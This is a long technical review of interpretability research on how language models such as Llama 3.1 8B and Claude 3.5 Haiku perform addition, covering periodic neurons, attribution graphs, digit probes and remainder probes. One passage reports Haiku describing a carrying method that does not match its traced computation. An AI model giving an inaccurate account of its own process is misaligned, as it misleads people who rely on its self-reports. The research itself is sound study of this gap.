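Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should have made the model answer "February", whatever the question was. The model gave the expected month about as often as it answers such questions correctly without the copying. Copying sums into questions about weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time. In questions about months and weekdays, the model did not output the number 14, so the later layers converted the copied sum into a month or weekday as they would convert the model's own sum.

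The opposite swap, from months to sums, shows that the model represents a numeric total for month questions. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14. Across all such swaps, it output the month question's total in 63% of cases. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both totals lead to September. This is strong evidence against a dial with 12 positions, which would have the same position for both.

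The correct total often appeared even when the model answered the months question wrongly. For example, twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, which is two years and six months. Llama gets this wrong, but the swap shows a total of 30. Many of its mistakes on months therefore happen after the addition, when it turns a large total into a month. Copying in large totals from plain sums produced similar mistakes, which also suggests that the error occurs in this step.

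Sometimes the answer was exactly 100 too large, such as 114 instead of 14, and Feucht and colleagues counted these answers as correct. They suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months, so the copied vector does not specify it. Circles like those in GPT-J, which cannot separate numbers 100 apart, would have the same effect.

Weekdays fit the pattern less well. Swaps from weekdays to sums gave totals that were consistently 4 too large, as if Monday were number 5 instead of number 1. Another experiment gave the best results when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They have no good explanation and call this part "messy". Because they chose each numbering after seeing which one worked, the weekday swaps are weaker evidence than the month and hour swaps.

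### Circles that count in tens

To see how the vector represents the total, Feucht and colleagues next trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the total for every period from 1 to 150. The clearest periods were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These include the periods of Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which fitted this model's sums less well than GPT-J's. The same probes also found circles in the vectors for months, weekdays and hours, so even for months the model has circles based on tens rather than twelves.

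To test whether the circles affect the answer, they changed the angles. "Four months after March" gives a total of 7. To turn this into 6, they moved the vector's position on the period-10 circle from 252° to 216° and on the period-5 circle from 144° to 72°, and so on for the other periods. The model should then answer "June" instead of "July". On average this steering worked well, including on tasks not used to train the probes, but results varied by question. It worked for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January".

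The changes also had to be unnaturally strong. Feucht and colleagues placed the new position ten times as far from the centre of each circle as the original one. Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of them are based, summarised the work in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) and, in a footnote, called the story "compelling, but incomplete" because the changes had to be so strong. Yudin (2026) repeated the experiment independently in *Algorithms in a real LLM* and found that a factor of five worked better than ten, raising the success rate from 66% to 79% for months and from 45% to 65% for weekdays.

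The experiment shows that the circles can control the answer when scaled by a factor of five, which is still far from normal operation. At their natural strength, something else may also help determine the answer. The swaps between tasks are better evidence on this point because they copy vectors from ordinary runs.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP at layer 18 has 14,336 neurons. To find the ones that write the total, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output lies within the subspace they had learned for the result:

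$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^T\mathbf{d} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. An $\omega$ of 1 means the neuron writes only within the subspace, and 0 means it writes nothing there. Most neurons scored low. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed it for plain sums.

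They repeated the selection for the other tasks, using a separate subspace for each. This selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The neurons not selected for months and weekdays have long periods. This makes sense, because the totals in those tasks never exceed 36, and only plain sums need the two neurons with a period of 100.

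Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the total, with one of the six periods, and writes to the circle with the same period. The neurons thus form six groups, whose outputs point in almost completely separate directions.

In Llama's gated MLPs, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings:

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{h}) \times (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

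The vectors $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are the neuron's gate and up weights, and $\mathbf{h}$ is its input. The function SiLU hardly changes large positive values and pushes negative ones towards zero.

On questions about hours, the two readings depend on different inputs in 17 of the 28 neurons. In neuron 8887, which has period 5, the gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. The up reading responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5, such as six hours. Their product is large only when both conditions hold. The total is then also one more than a multiple of 5, as in 15 + 6 = 21. Eight hours after 13:00 also gives 21, but the gate would not respond because 13 is not a multiple of 5, so the other five neurons with period 5 must handle such cases.

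The Clock algorithm needs this kind of multiplication. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama uses its gated MLPs this way, but they do not show that the products follow the Clock's formulas. The other 11 neurons respond to both inputs in both readings. On plain sums, all 28 neurons do, perhaps because the two numbers are already partly combined when they reach the neurons. The clearest evidence of how Llama multiplies its inputs therefore comes from questions about the time, not from the sums that other studies used.

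### Arrows that add up

Each neuron in a group adds an arrow to the group's circle. The arrow has a fixed direction, and its length depends on the neuron's activation (a negative activation reverses the arrow). No single neuron gives the answer, but the sum of the group's arrows points roughly at the correct position.

For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22. The arrows for period 5 should add up to an arrow at 144°, the position of 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22. Those for period 10 should add up to an arrow at 72°, the position of 2, 12 and 22. The actual activations came close to the expected angles for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The neurons with periods of 50 and 100 were almost inactive.

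The four active circles cannot distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, because these numbers differ by multiples of 20 and share a position on each circle. But the model has to answer 22:00, not 02:00. Information about the rough size of the total must come from neurons that fell below the threshold or from other layers.

The shortest circle has only two neurons, which together indicate whether the total is odd or even. Neuron 10297 fires when an even and an odd number add up to an odd total, and neuron 1712 fires when two even numbers add up to an even total. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two neurons to zero, the model's predictions became less certain, and probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it. For six months after August, for example, the total of 14 would become harder to tell from 13 or 15. This is direct evidence that the model uses short periods to separate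 neighbouring numbers.

### Removing the neurons

Feucht and colleagues tested all 28 neurons together in three ways. They set the neurons to zero, reversed the sign of their activations, and set every other neuron in the layer to zero instead. The offsets in this table stay within one cycle:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left in layer 18's MLP | Without the 28 | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
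| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

These are large effects for so few neurons. Reversing them does more damage than removing them, as expected if their arrows point at the answer, because reversed arrows point at a wrong one. The second column shows that the rest of this MLP contributes little. It does not show that 28 neurons can add by themselves, since the other 31 layers and all the attention heads were still working. Most of the errors on plain sums in that column occurred when both numbers were large, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

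Without the 28 neurons, the model still gets about a quarter of the sums right, far more than chance. Yudin also found signs that something else can partly compute the answer. Removing the circles from the vector at layer 18 reduced accuracy only from 92% to 86% on small sums and from 66% to 62% on months. Using new probes, Yudin then found more circles in what remained. When Yudin removed circles from all eight layers from 15 to 22, the model still answered 29% of weekday questions correctly, about twice the chance rate.

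Yudin concludes that layers 18 to 22 hold several independent copies of the mechanism, but another result is hard to reconcile with this. With probes trained separately for each layer, removing the circles at layer 18, 19 or 20 alone reduced accuracy on weekday problems from 69% to about 25%. Independent copies in the other layers should have made up for the loss. The drop fits better with a single signal that passes through these layers in turn. The drop also conflicts with the small effect of the first removal at layer 18, and Yudin does not explain the difference.

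Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found the same neurons using three transcoders for layer 18. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Most of the units that wrote to the subspace for sums matched individual neurons among the 28, and only these units had strong effects. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. The result is therefore less likely to depend on treating neurons as the basic parts of the model, though Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the units with the same subspace and threshold as Feucht and colleagues.

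In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in layer 18 without using the subspace, scoring each by how much a small change in it would affect the answer. The top 40 for plain sums included 17 of the 28. The overlap was greater for the smaller sets: 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Both methods identify a common core of neurons, but the number 28 depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

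### How general the mechanism is

Llama uses these neurons for months, weekdays, hours and numbers, so they do not depend on what the numbers stand for. Goodfire suggests that training favours such reuse because a model must learn everything with a limited number of parameters. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it in this case.

Some evidence suggests that the reuse extends to ordinary writing. Shilov and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and searched for neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 supports addition. In a sentence about 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model predicted "three" for the rest. Without the eight neurons, it predicted "four". The search did not start from a list of tasks, although they had added some passages that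 target behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. They do not report how many of the eight are among the 28.

The model also has to recognise what to add, so reusing the same neurons does not guarantee good answers. Feucht and colleagues tried other wordings, and accuracy fell from 81% on the standard months question to 51% on one about a birthday and 19% on one about a pregnancy. Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy further in every wording. On a question about the time of a flight, however, accuracy was 20% when only these neurons were kept in the MLP and 23% when they were removed, so other neurons in the layer must matter for that question. The attention heads that bring the numbers to the last token may also differ between wordings. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which the heads that do this for bare sums were not enough for word problems or code.

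The mechanism also seems limited to addition. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", or questions about how far apart two months are. For multiplication, Shilov and colleagues found a separate group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, which the model also uses to factorise numbers and convert kilometres to miles.

Its failure at explicit modular arithmetic is more surprising. Finding (8 + 6) mod 12 takes the same calculation as finding the month six months after August, but Llama 3.1 8B does badly on explicit questions with 7, 12 or 24 as the modulus, even when the totals are no larger than those in the questions about weekdays, months and hours. Engels and colleagues had seen the same failure in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 8B evidently has no general method for finding remainders that it can apply whenever it needs one.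 It may have learned to convert totals to months, days and hours separately, which would also explain why it does worse on large totals, since these are probably rarer in its training text. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

All the detailed evidence comes from one model. Yudin briefly examined Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, and found strong circles only for periods of 2 and 100. This preliminary result suggests that even models of similar size may not share all six periods.

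## Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models: separate computations for separate digits

In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons with short periods determine the last digit of a sum, while other parts of the model have to supply its rough size. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, divides addition in a similar way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path through the model computes an approximate answer near 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar split in GPT-2 XL, which uses long waves for size and short waves for remainders.

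### Attribution graphs

Single neurons in a large model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder to imitate all of Haiku's MLPs, using 30 million units called features. Only a few hundred features are active on any token, and people can often describe what a feature responds to.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that are active on one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each contributes to the others and to the answer. The researchers remove the weak contributions and group similar features by hand. The graph describes the transcoder, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, they suppress or swap features in Haiku itself and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

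To label the features involved in addition, they ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature, much as Nikankin and colleagues did with neurons.

### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph contains these steps:

| Step | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read an input | One number is near 57 | One number ends in 9 |
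| Combine the inputs | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |

Neither path can produce the answer alone. The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, 3 away, and 85, 7 away. If the model picks the nearest candidate, its estimate can be off by almost 5 without changing the answer. A larger error would make the answer wrong by 10, which is the mistake GPT-J makes most often.

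Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle row "lookup table" features. The last-digit features amount to a memorised addition table for one-digit numbers, like the one children learn.

Haiku needs this middle step because a feature only adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature fired for every pair of digits that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sum of its totals for those two pairs must equal the sum of its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four digits contribute to both sums. If the first two totals are high enough to make the feature fire, at least one of the other two is as well, so the feature also fires for a pair that doesn't add up to 5. Haiku avoids this by first detecting particular pairs and then grouping those with the same result. Llama's gated neurons don't have this limitation because they multiply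 two readings.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the two paths by reversing the activations of selected features. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the path for the last digit but left the estimate near 92, and Haiku answered 98. The model seems to have added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But reversing the features for 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiment is good evidence that the paths are separate, but it doesn't confirm every step of the path for the last digit.

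They also found the same families of features in a small 18-layer research model, though its features were less precise. That model got 98.6% of the sums right, and Haiku got all of them right. This looks like extension, with the stronger model using a more precise version of the same mechanism. However, this compares only two models, and the researchers did not test whether the more precise features cause the higher accuracy.

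### From sums to journal volumes

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sums. One is a table of astronomical observations in which earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes and a new one began at minute 6. The feature is active where the model predicts that this period will end at minute 45.

Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. The citation doesn't include 1959, so the model has to supply it from what it learned about the journal in training. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore affects the answer here too, much as 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B affect its answers about both sums and months.

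The result of an addition can also be an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to output "9". Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, lead later layers to multiply the 9 by 3, and Haiku outputs 27. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition, or how it finds the right numbers to add.

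### Haiku's explanation of its method

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They also traced the answer "95" in that conversation, and the graph showed the same two paths as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions. Neither requires the explanation to match the computation. However, the evidence comes from one conversation about one sum, and the graph is incomplete, so the model may also compute a carry that the method does not capture.

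### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic says the same in a summary of the research and adds that understanding one graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

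Some of the gap comes from the transcoder, which reproduces the outputs of Haiku's MLPs with an average normalised error of about 22%. The graphs include this error as extra nodes that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so it shows what information moved to the equals sign but not why. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, so there is no faithfulness score for 36 + 59 to compare with those for open models.

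### Newer Claude models

Later work at Anthropic studied arithmetic with several steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method that takes a vector from the middle of the model and ranks words by how much more likely the vector would, on average, make the model to write them. The researchers applied it to Claude Opus 4.5 as it computed (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. The first intermediate result, 21, ranked first about 71% of the way through the layers. The second, 42, did so about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that these depths matter for the computation.

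Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do such a calculation while writing something else. The researchers told it to work out 3² – 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the method showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

These experiments show the order of the steps but not how the model turns 4 and 17 into 21, so they don't show whether newer Claude models still use Haiku's two paths. In a related test, the researchers replaced the vector for one number word with the vector for another, but the model's answers often didn't change to match. The researchers suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the representations it can put into words, or that their method may read numbers poorly. The first possibility would fit Haiku's mistaken account of its own method, but the test wasn't designed to explain that account.

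### Digits inside a single token

Estimating a sum to within 5 is much harder for 347 + 231 than for 36 + 59, because the sum is larger but the margin is the same. A model could avoid needing such a precise estimate by computing the tens digit separately, as well as the units digit. It would first need access to the digits, but Llama 3 8B receives 347 as a single token that doesn't mark the 7 as the units digit.

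Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first saw signs that models represent digits separately in the mistakes the models made. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the mistakes affected only one digit. Such a model is more likely to answer 823 than 834 when the correct sum is 833. If it represented numbers as imprecise positions on a number line, 834 would be the more likely mistake. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake when it added 15 numbers.

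Levy and Geva found a similar pattern when they asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in one digit. The model was wrong for 6% of the pairs that differ in the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If it compared the numbers by their positions on a number line, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest, because they are the furthest apart.

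They then trained a probe for each digit. Each probe learns to project the model's vector onto a plane where the values 0 to 9 lie around a circle. On numbers up to 2,000 that were not in the probes' training data, the probes together recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. Mistral has a separate token for each digit, so the two results suggest that digit representations do not depend on the tokenizer. Probes for most other bases were right no more than about 20% of the time. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

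These results do not show that the model has a separate circle for each digit, because smooth circles with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 could also produce high accuracy in base 10. On the helix's circle with period 100, 70 and 79 are 32.4° apart, while 79 and 80 are 3.6° apart. On a separate circle for the tens digit, 70 and 79 would share a position and 80 would be 36° away. But a probe could also read the tens digit from the smooth circle by treating each tenth of it as one digit. If the model uses smooth circles, the probes should make most of their mistakes near boundaries such as the one between 79 and 80.

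To find out whether Llama uses these representations, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =". At layer 3, they moved the vector to the opposite side of the circle for the tens digit, which should change 7 to 2 and produce the answer 325. The results were:

| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

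Changing the number along a straight line instead gave the intended answer less than 1% of the time, so the circles do have some effect. That effect is limited, because the researchers had to multiply the change by 19, the largest factor at which the model still wrote a number. A "close" result is also weak evidence for the hundreds digit, since about a fifth of all numbers below 1,000 lie within 100 of a typical target. Levy and Geva accept that the model may have other representations of the same number, or may have copied some information onwards before layer 3. Adding zero also tests how the model represents a number more than how it adds.

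### Separate neurons for 347 + 231

In *Modular Arithmetic*, researchers at the German Research Center for AI investigated whether models also compute each digit separately. They used three-digit sums without carries. For 347 + 231, working digit by digit means computing 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2 to get 578.

To find neurons for the units, they sorted 1,000 sums by their pair of units digits, so that 347 + 231 was grouped with 767 + 211. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score:

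$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $c$ is a pair of digits, such as 7 and 1, and $n_c$ is the number of sums that contain it in the chosen position. The neuron's average activation is $\mu_c$ on those sums and $\mu$ on all sums, and $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance around $\mu_c$. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to different pairs but similarly to all sums with the same pair. With a score of 0.6, the pair of digits explains 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, of the variance in the neuron's activation.

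The researchers repeated this for the tens and hundreds and put every neuron above a threshold into the group for that digit. In the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons, or roughly 8,600 per layer, belong to at least one group. Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons per layer to keep the model's performance high. A neuron can respond to a digit without affecting the answer, so many neurons in the groups are probably unnecessary. The groups hardly overlap at thresholds of 0.7 or more, but the best results for the units and tens in Llama 3 8B came from lower thresholds.

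To test the groups, the researchers copied one group's activations from one sum into another. Suppose they copy from 347 + 512 = 859 into 347 + 231 = 578. If the groups are separate, copying the units group should change the answer from 578 to 579. Copying the tens group should give 558, and copying the hundreds group 878.

### Results in models of different sizes

The researchers tested four models that had no additional training in arithmetic or in following instructions. The last three columns show how often copying a group changed only the intended digit, in sums that differ in the second number:

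| Model | Tokens for 347 | Accuracy on addition | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | One | 99.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | One | 100% | 51.0% | 33.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | One | 100% | 24.0% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Three | 98.5% | Not comparable | Not comparable | Not comparable |

OLMo 2 7B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The results were similar when the sums differed in the first number. In subtraction, success rates were 53% to 64% for OLMo, 20% to 51% for Llama 3 8B and 8% to 21% for Llama 3 70B. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best for each digit and model, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

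The 70B model is the hardest to change, but its changes are more precise. When the researchers copied the units group in the 8B model, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. Only 31 of those points went to the intended answer, while 11 went to the number in which the tens digit had changed too, and about 30 went to numbers that were not a mixture of the two answers' digits. In the 70B model, the original answer lost only 37 points, but 23 of them went to the intended answer. The intended answer also received a larger share of the lost probability in the 70B model for the tens (62%, compared with 40%) and the hundreds (72%, compared with 59%).

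Du and colleagues' method also worked less often in the 70B model than in the 8B model. If the larger model does spread each digit over more neurons, the neurons that weren't copied counteract the copied group. Either way, the lower success rates are not good evidence that the 70B model separates the digits less cleanly. Success rates also differ between OLMo and Llama 3 8B, which are close in size, so size isn't the only influence.

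Gemma 2 9B writes only the first digit of 578 in one pass, so its results have to be treated separately. For that digit, the researchers found a hundreds group with 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer, a tens group that is large only in layers 28 to 31, and no units group. They suggest that the tens group checks whether there is a carry into the hundreds. Copying the hundreds group changed the first digit almost every time, but they call this result "somewhat trivial" because they had replaced most of each MLP. The Gemma results show that the model focuses on the digit it is about to write, but not that the same circuits exist whatever the tokenizer.

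The researchers also found individual neurons in Llama 3 8B that follow rules like those Nikankin and colleagues described. One neuron in the units group fires when the result is even, and one in the hundreds group fires when the result is between 900 and 999. The researchers propose that heuristic neurons are parts of the digit groups. This is plausible, but they checked only the 20 highest-scoring neurons per group and layer, by eye. Neurons that work with circles would also fall into such groups, because a neuron with period 10 responds only to the units digit.

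### Carrying

A model that computed each digit entirely separately would get 347 + 415 wrong, because the units add up to 12 and the 1 carries into the tens. *Modular Arithmetic* tests how Llama 3 8B handles this carry. The researchers copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the group also controls the carry, or 572 if it controls only the last digit.

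The probability of answers like 572 rose most, and that of answers like 582 rose much less. The same happened between the tens and the hundreds. The researchers conclude that the model probably determines carries with other neurons. But their selection method may have contributed to this result, because they chose the groups using only sums without carries. A neuron that fires only when there is a carry would be silent in all of these sums and could not score highly.

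The two paths in Haiku suggest how a model could add without computing a separate carry. Haiku estimates 36 + 59 from the whole numbers, not just their tens digits, so the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. The experiments with Haiku do not test this directly. The swap that changed 1995 to 1998 replaced 6 + 9 with 9 + 9, and both sums carry a 1.

Some evidence suggests that Llama represents carries explicitly. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the middle layers, the probes could read both the sums of individual digits and whether there was a carry. In later layers, they could read the digits of the final result almost perfectly. This order is consistent with the model adding the digits first and then correcting for carries, but the evidence comes only from probes.

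The hardest case is a carry that passes through several digits. In 347 + 653, the tens add up to only 9, but the carry from the units makes them 10, which in turn changes the hundreds. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024), which covers 44 models trained only on addition, subtraction or both, reports that small transformers can learn to handle such chains exactly. This doesn't show that language models do the same, because they aren't trained only on arithmetic.

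## Number representations from 124 million to 671 billion parameters

Researchers have traced addition in detail in only a few models, most of them with 6 to 9 billion parameters. *Convergent Evolution* covers a much wider range, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Four of the five researchers behind it had earlier found short periods in GPT-2 XL. Here they tested which properties of a number a probe can read from each model's number embeddings, its starting vectors for numbers. They did not study how the models add.

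### Peaks without a model

The Fourier transform splits the changes from one number's vector to the next into waves, and a strong wave appears as a peak at its period. The researchers found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained language model they examined. These included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, the non-transformer Mamba, and older word embeddings such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector.

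They then counted how often each number occurs in a body of text, without using a model, and found the same peaks.

The likely reason is that people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more common than others of similar size. This is partly because people use round numbers as approximations. A speaker can say 100 when the true figure is 103, but not 103 when it is 100.

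If the counts jump at every multiple of 10, with smaller jumps at 5, 15 and 25, they roughly repeat every 10 numbers. A jagged pattern like this combines smooth waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 (10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5). These include all four short periods that stood out in GPT-2 XL.

These peaks would therefore also appear in a model whose embeddings reflected only how common each number is, so they are weak evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic. The experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J provide much stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the waves and measured the effect on the answers.

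### A peak with no readable remainder

The last digit of a number is its remainder after division by 10, or $n \bmod 10$. For a model to use it easily, the vectors for 7, 17 and 347 must share a feature that a later layer can detect. The researchers tested this with a linear probe, which scores each possible remainder with a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

The size of a peak depends on something else. The total strength of the waves that repeat every $T$ numbers is

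$$\Phi_T = \frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is how many numbers there are, $\mu_r$ is the average vector of those with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ is the average of them all. A peak therefore measures how far apart the group averages are, and ignores how widely the numbers in each group are scattered. If the averages coincide, no linear probe can do better than guessing. The researchers prove that the reverse does not hold: a peak can be as large as one likes while the best linear probe stays arbitrarily close to guessing.

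Their proof uses an invented embedding that places each number at a point on a line:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{T} \right\rfloor$$

The second term is $n/T$ rounded down. With $T = 10$, the number 347 lies at $7A + 34B$, so $A$ spreads numbers out by their last digit and $B$ by the digits before it. The researchers set $A$ to 5 and compared two values of $B$ for the numbers from 0 to 999:

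| | $B$ = 0.03 | $B$ = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of 347 | 36.02 | 1,089 |
| Its neighbours on the line | 337 (35.99) and 357 (36.05) | 350 (1,085) and 351 (1,090) |
| Accuracy of the best linear probe for the last digit | Near perfect | About 10.9% |
| Strength of the peak at period 10 | The same | The same |

When numbers lie on a line, a linear probe can only divide them into ten stretches and assign one last digit to each. When $B$ is small, all the numbers ending in 7 lie in a stretch of their own. When $B$ is large, every stretch contains all ten last digits in nearly equal proportions, so the probe is right about one time in ten. The peak stays the same because the $B$ term moves all ten group averages by the same amount.

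Trained networks can also have a strong periodic peak without linearly readable remainders. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, was trained on the same text as a transformer. Its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but linear probes for remainders did no better than chance. Its pattern of waves closely matched that of the raw counts, so its embeddings may hold little about numbers beyond how common they are. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it, made some of the remainders readable.

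### Remainders in eight models

Raw accuracies are hard to compare between remainders, because guessing is right half the time for odd or even but only a tenth of the time for the last digit. The researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which removes the effect of guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A probe that guesses scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. An accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 10% for odd or even, but 50% for the last digit. For numbers that are a single token, the scores in percent were:

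| Model | Parameters | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 8 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.4 | –3.5 | 64.5 | 98.5 | –9.4 | 36.9 | –6.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 99.8 | –10.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 | –12.8 | 32.0 | –8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 | –7.1 | 29.9 | –2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
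| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 99.9 | –10.1 | 53.6 | –1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 100.0 | –8.1 | 41.4 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | –10.2 | 54.5 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

A linear probe can read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in every model, including the smallest. Results for other divisors vary much more between models. For division by 3, the score rises from 34.3% to 73.7% and then 99.8% in the three Llama models, while both GPT-2 models are at chance. DeepSeek-V3 is the only model in which the probe can read the remainder after division by 7.

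The middling scores for 8 and 9 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a probe can score well above zero using only the remainder for a smaller divisor. If a probe could recover only the remainder after division by 4, there would be two possible remainders for division by 8, and guessing between them would give a kappa of 43%. Recovering only the remainder after division by 3 would leave three possibilities for division by 9, and guessing among them would give 25%. Only DeepSeek-V3 scores far above these levels.

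### Size and other differences

The table offers some evidence that larger models represent more properties of numbers, but size explains the differences between models poorly. Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4% on division by 3, while Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a similar design and more than twice the parameters, scores 48.5%. GPT-2 XL is 12 times as large as GPT-2 but does no better on division by 3. Llama 3.2 1B is slightly smaller than GPT-2 XL but does clearly better. On division by 4, Llama 3 8B does worse than both smaller Llama models.

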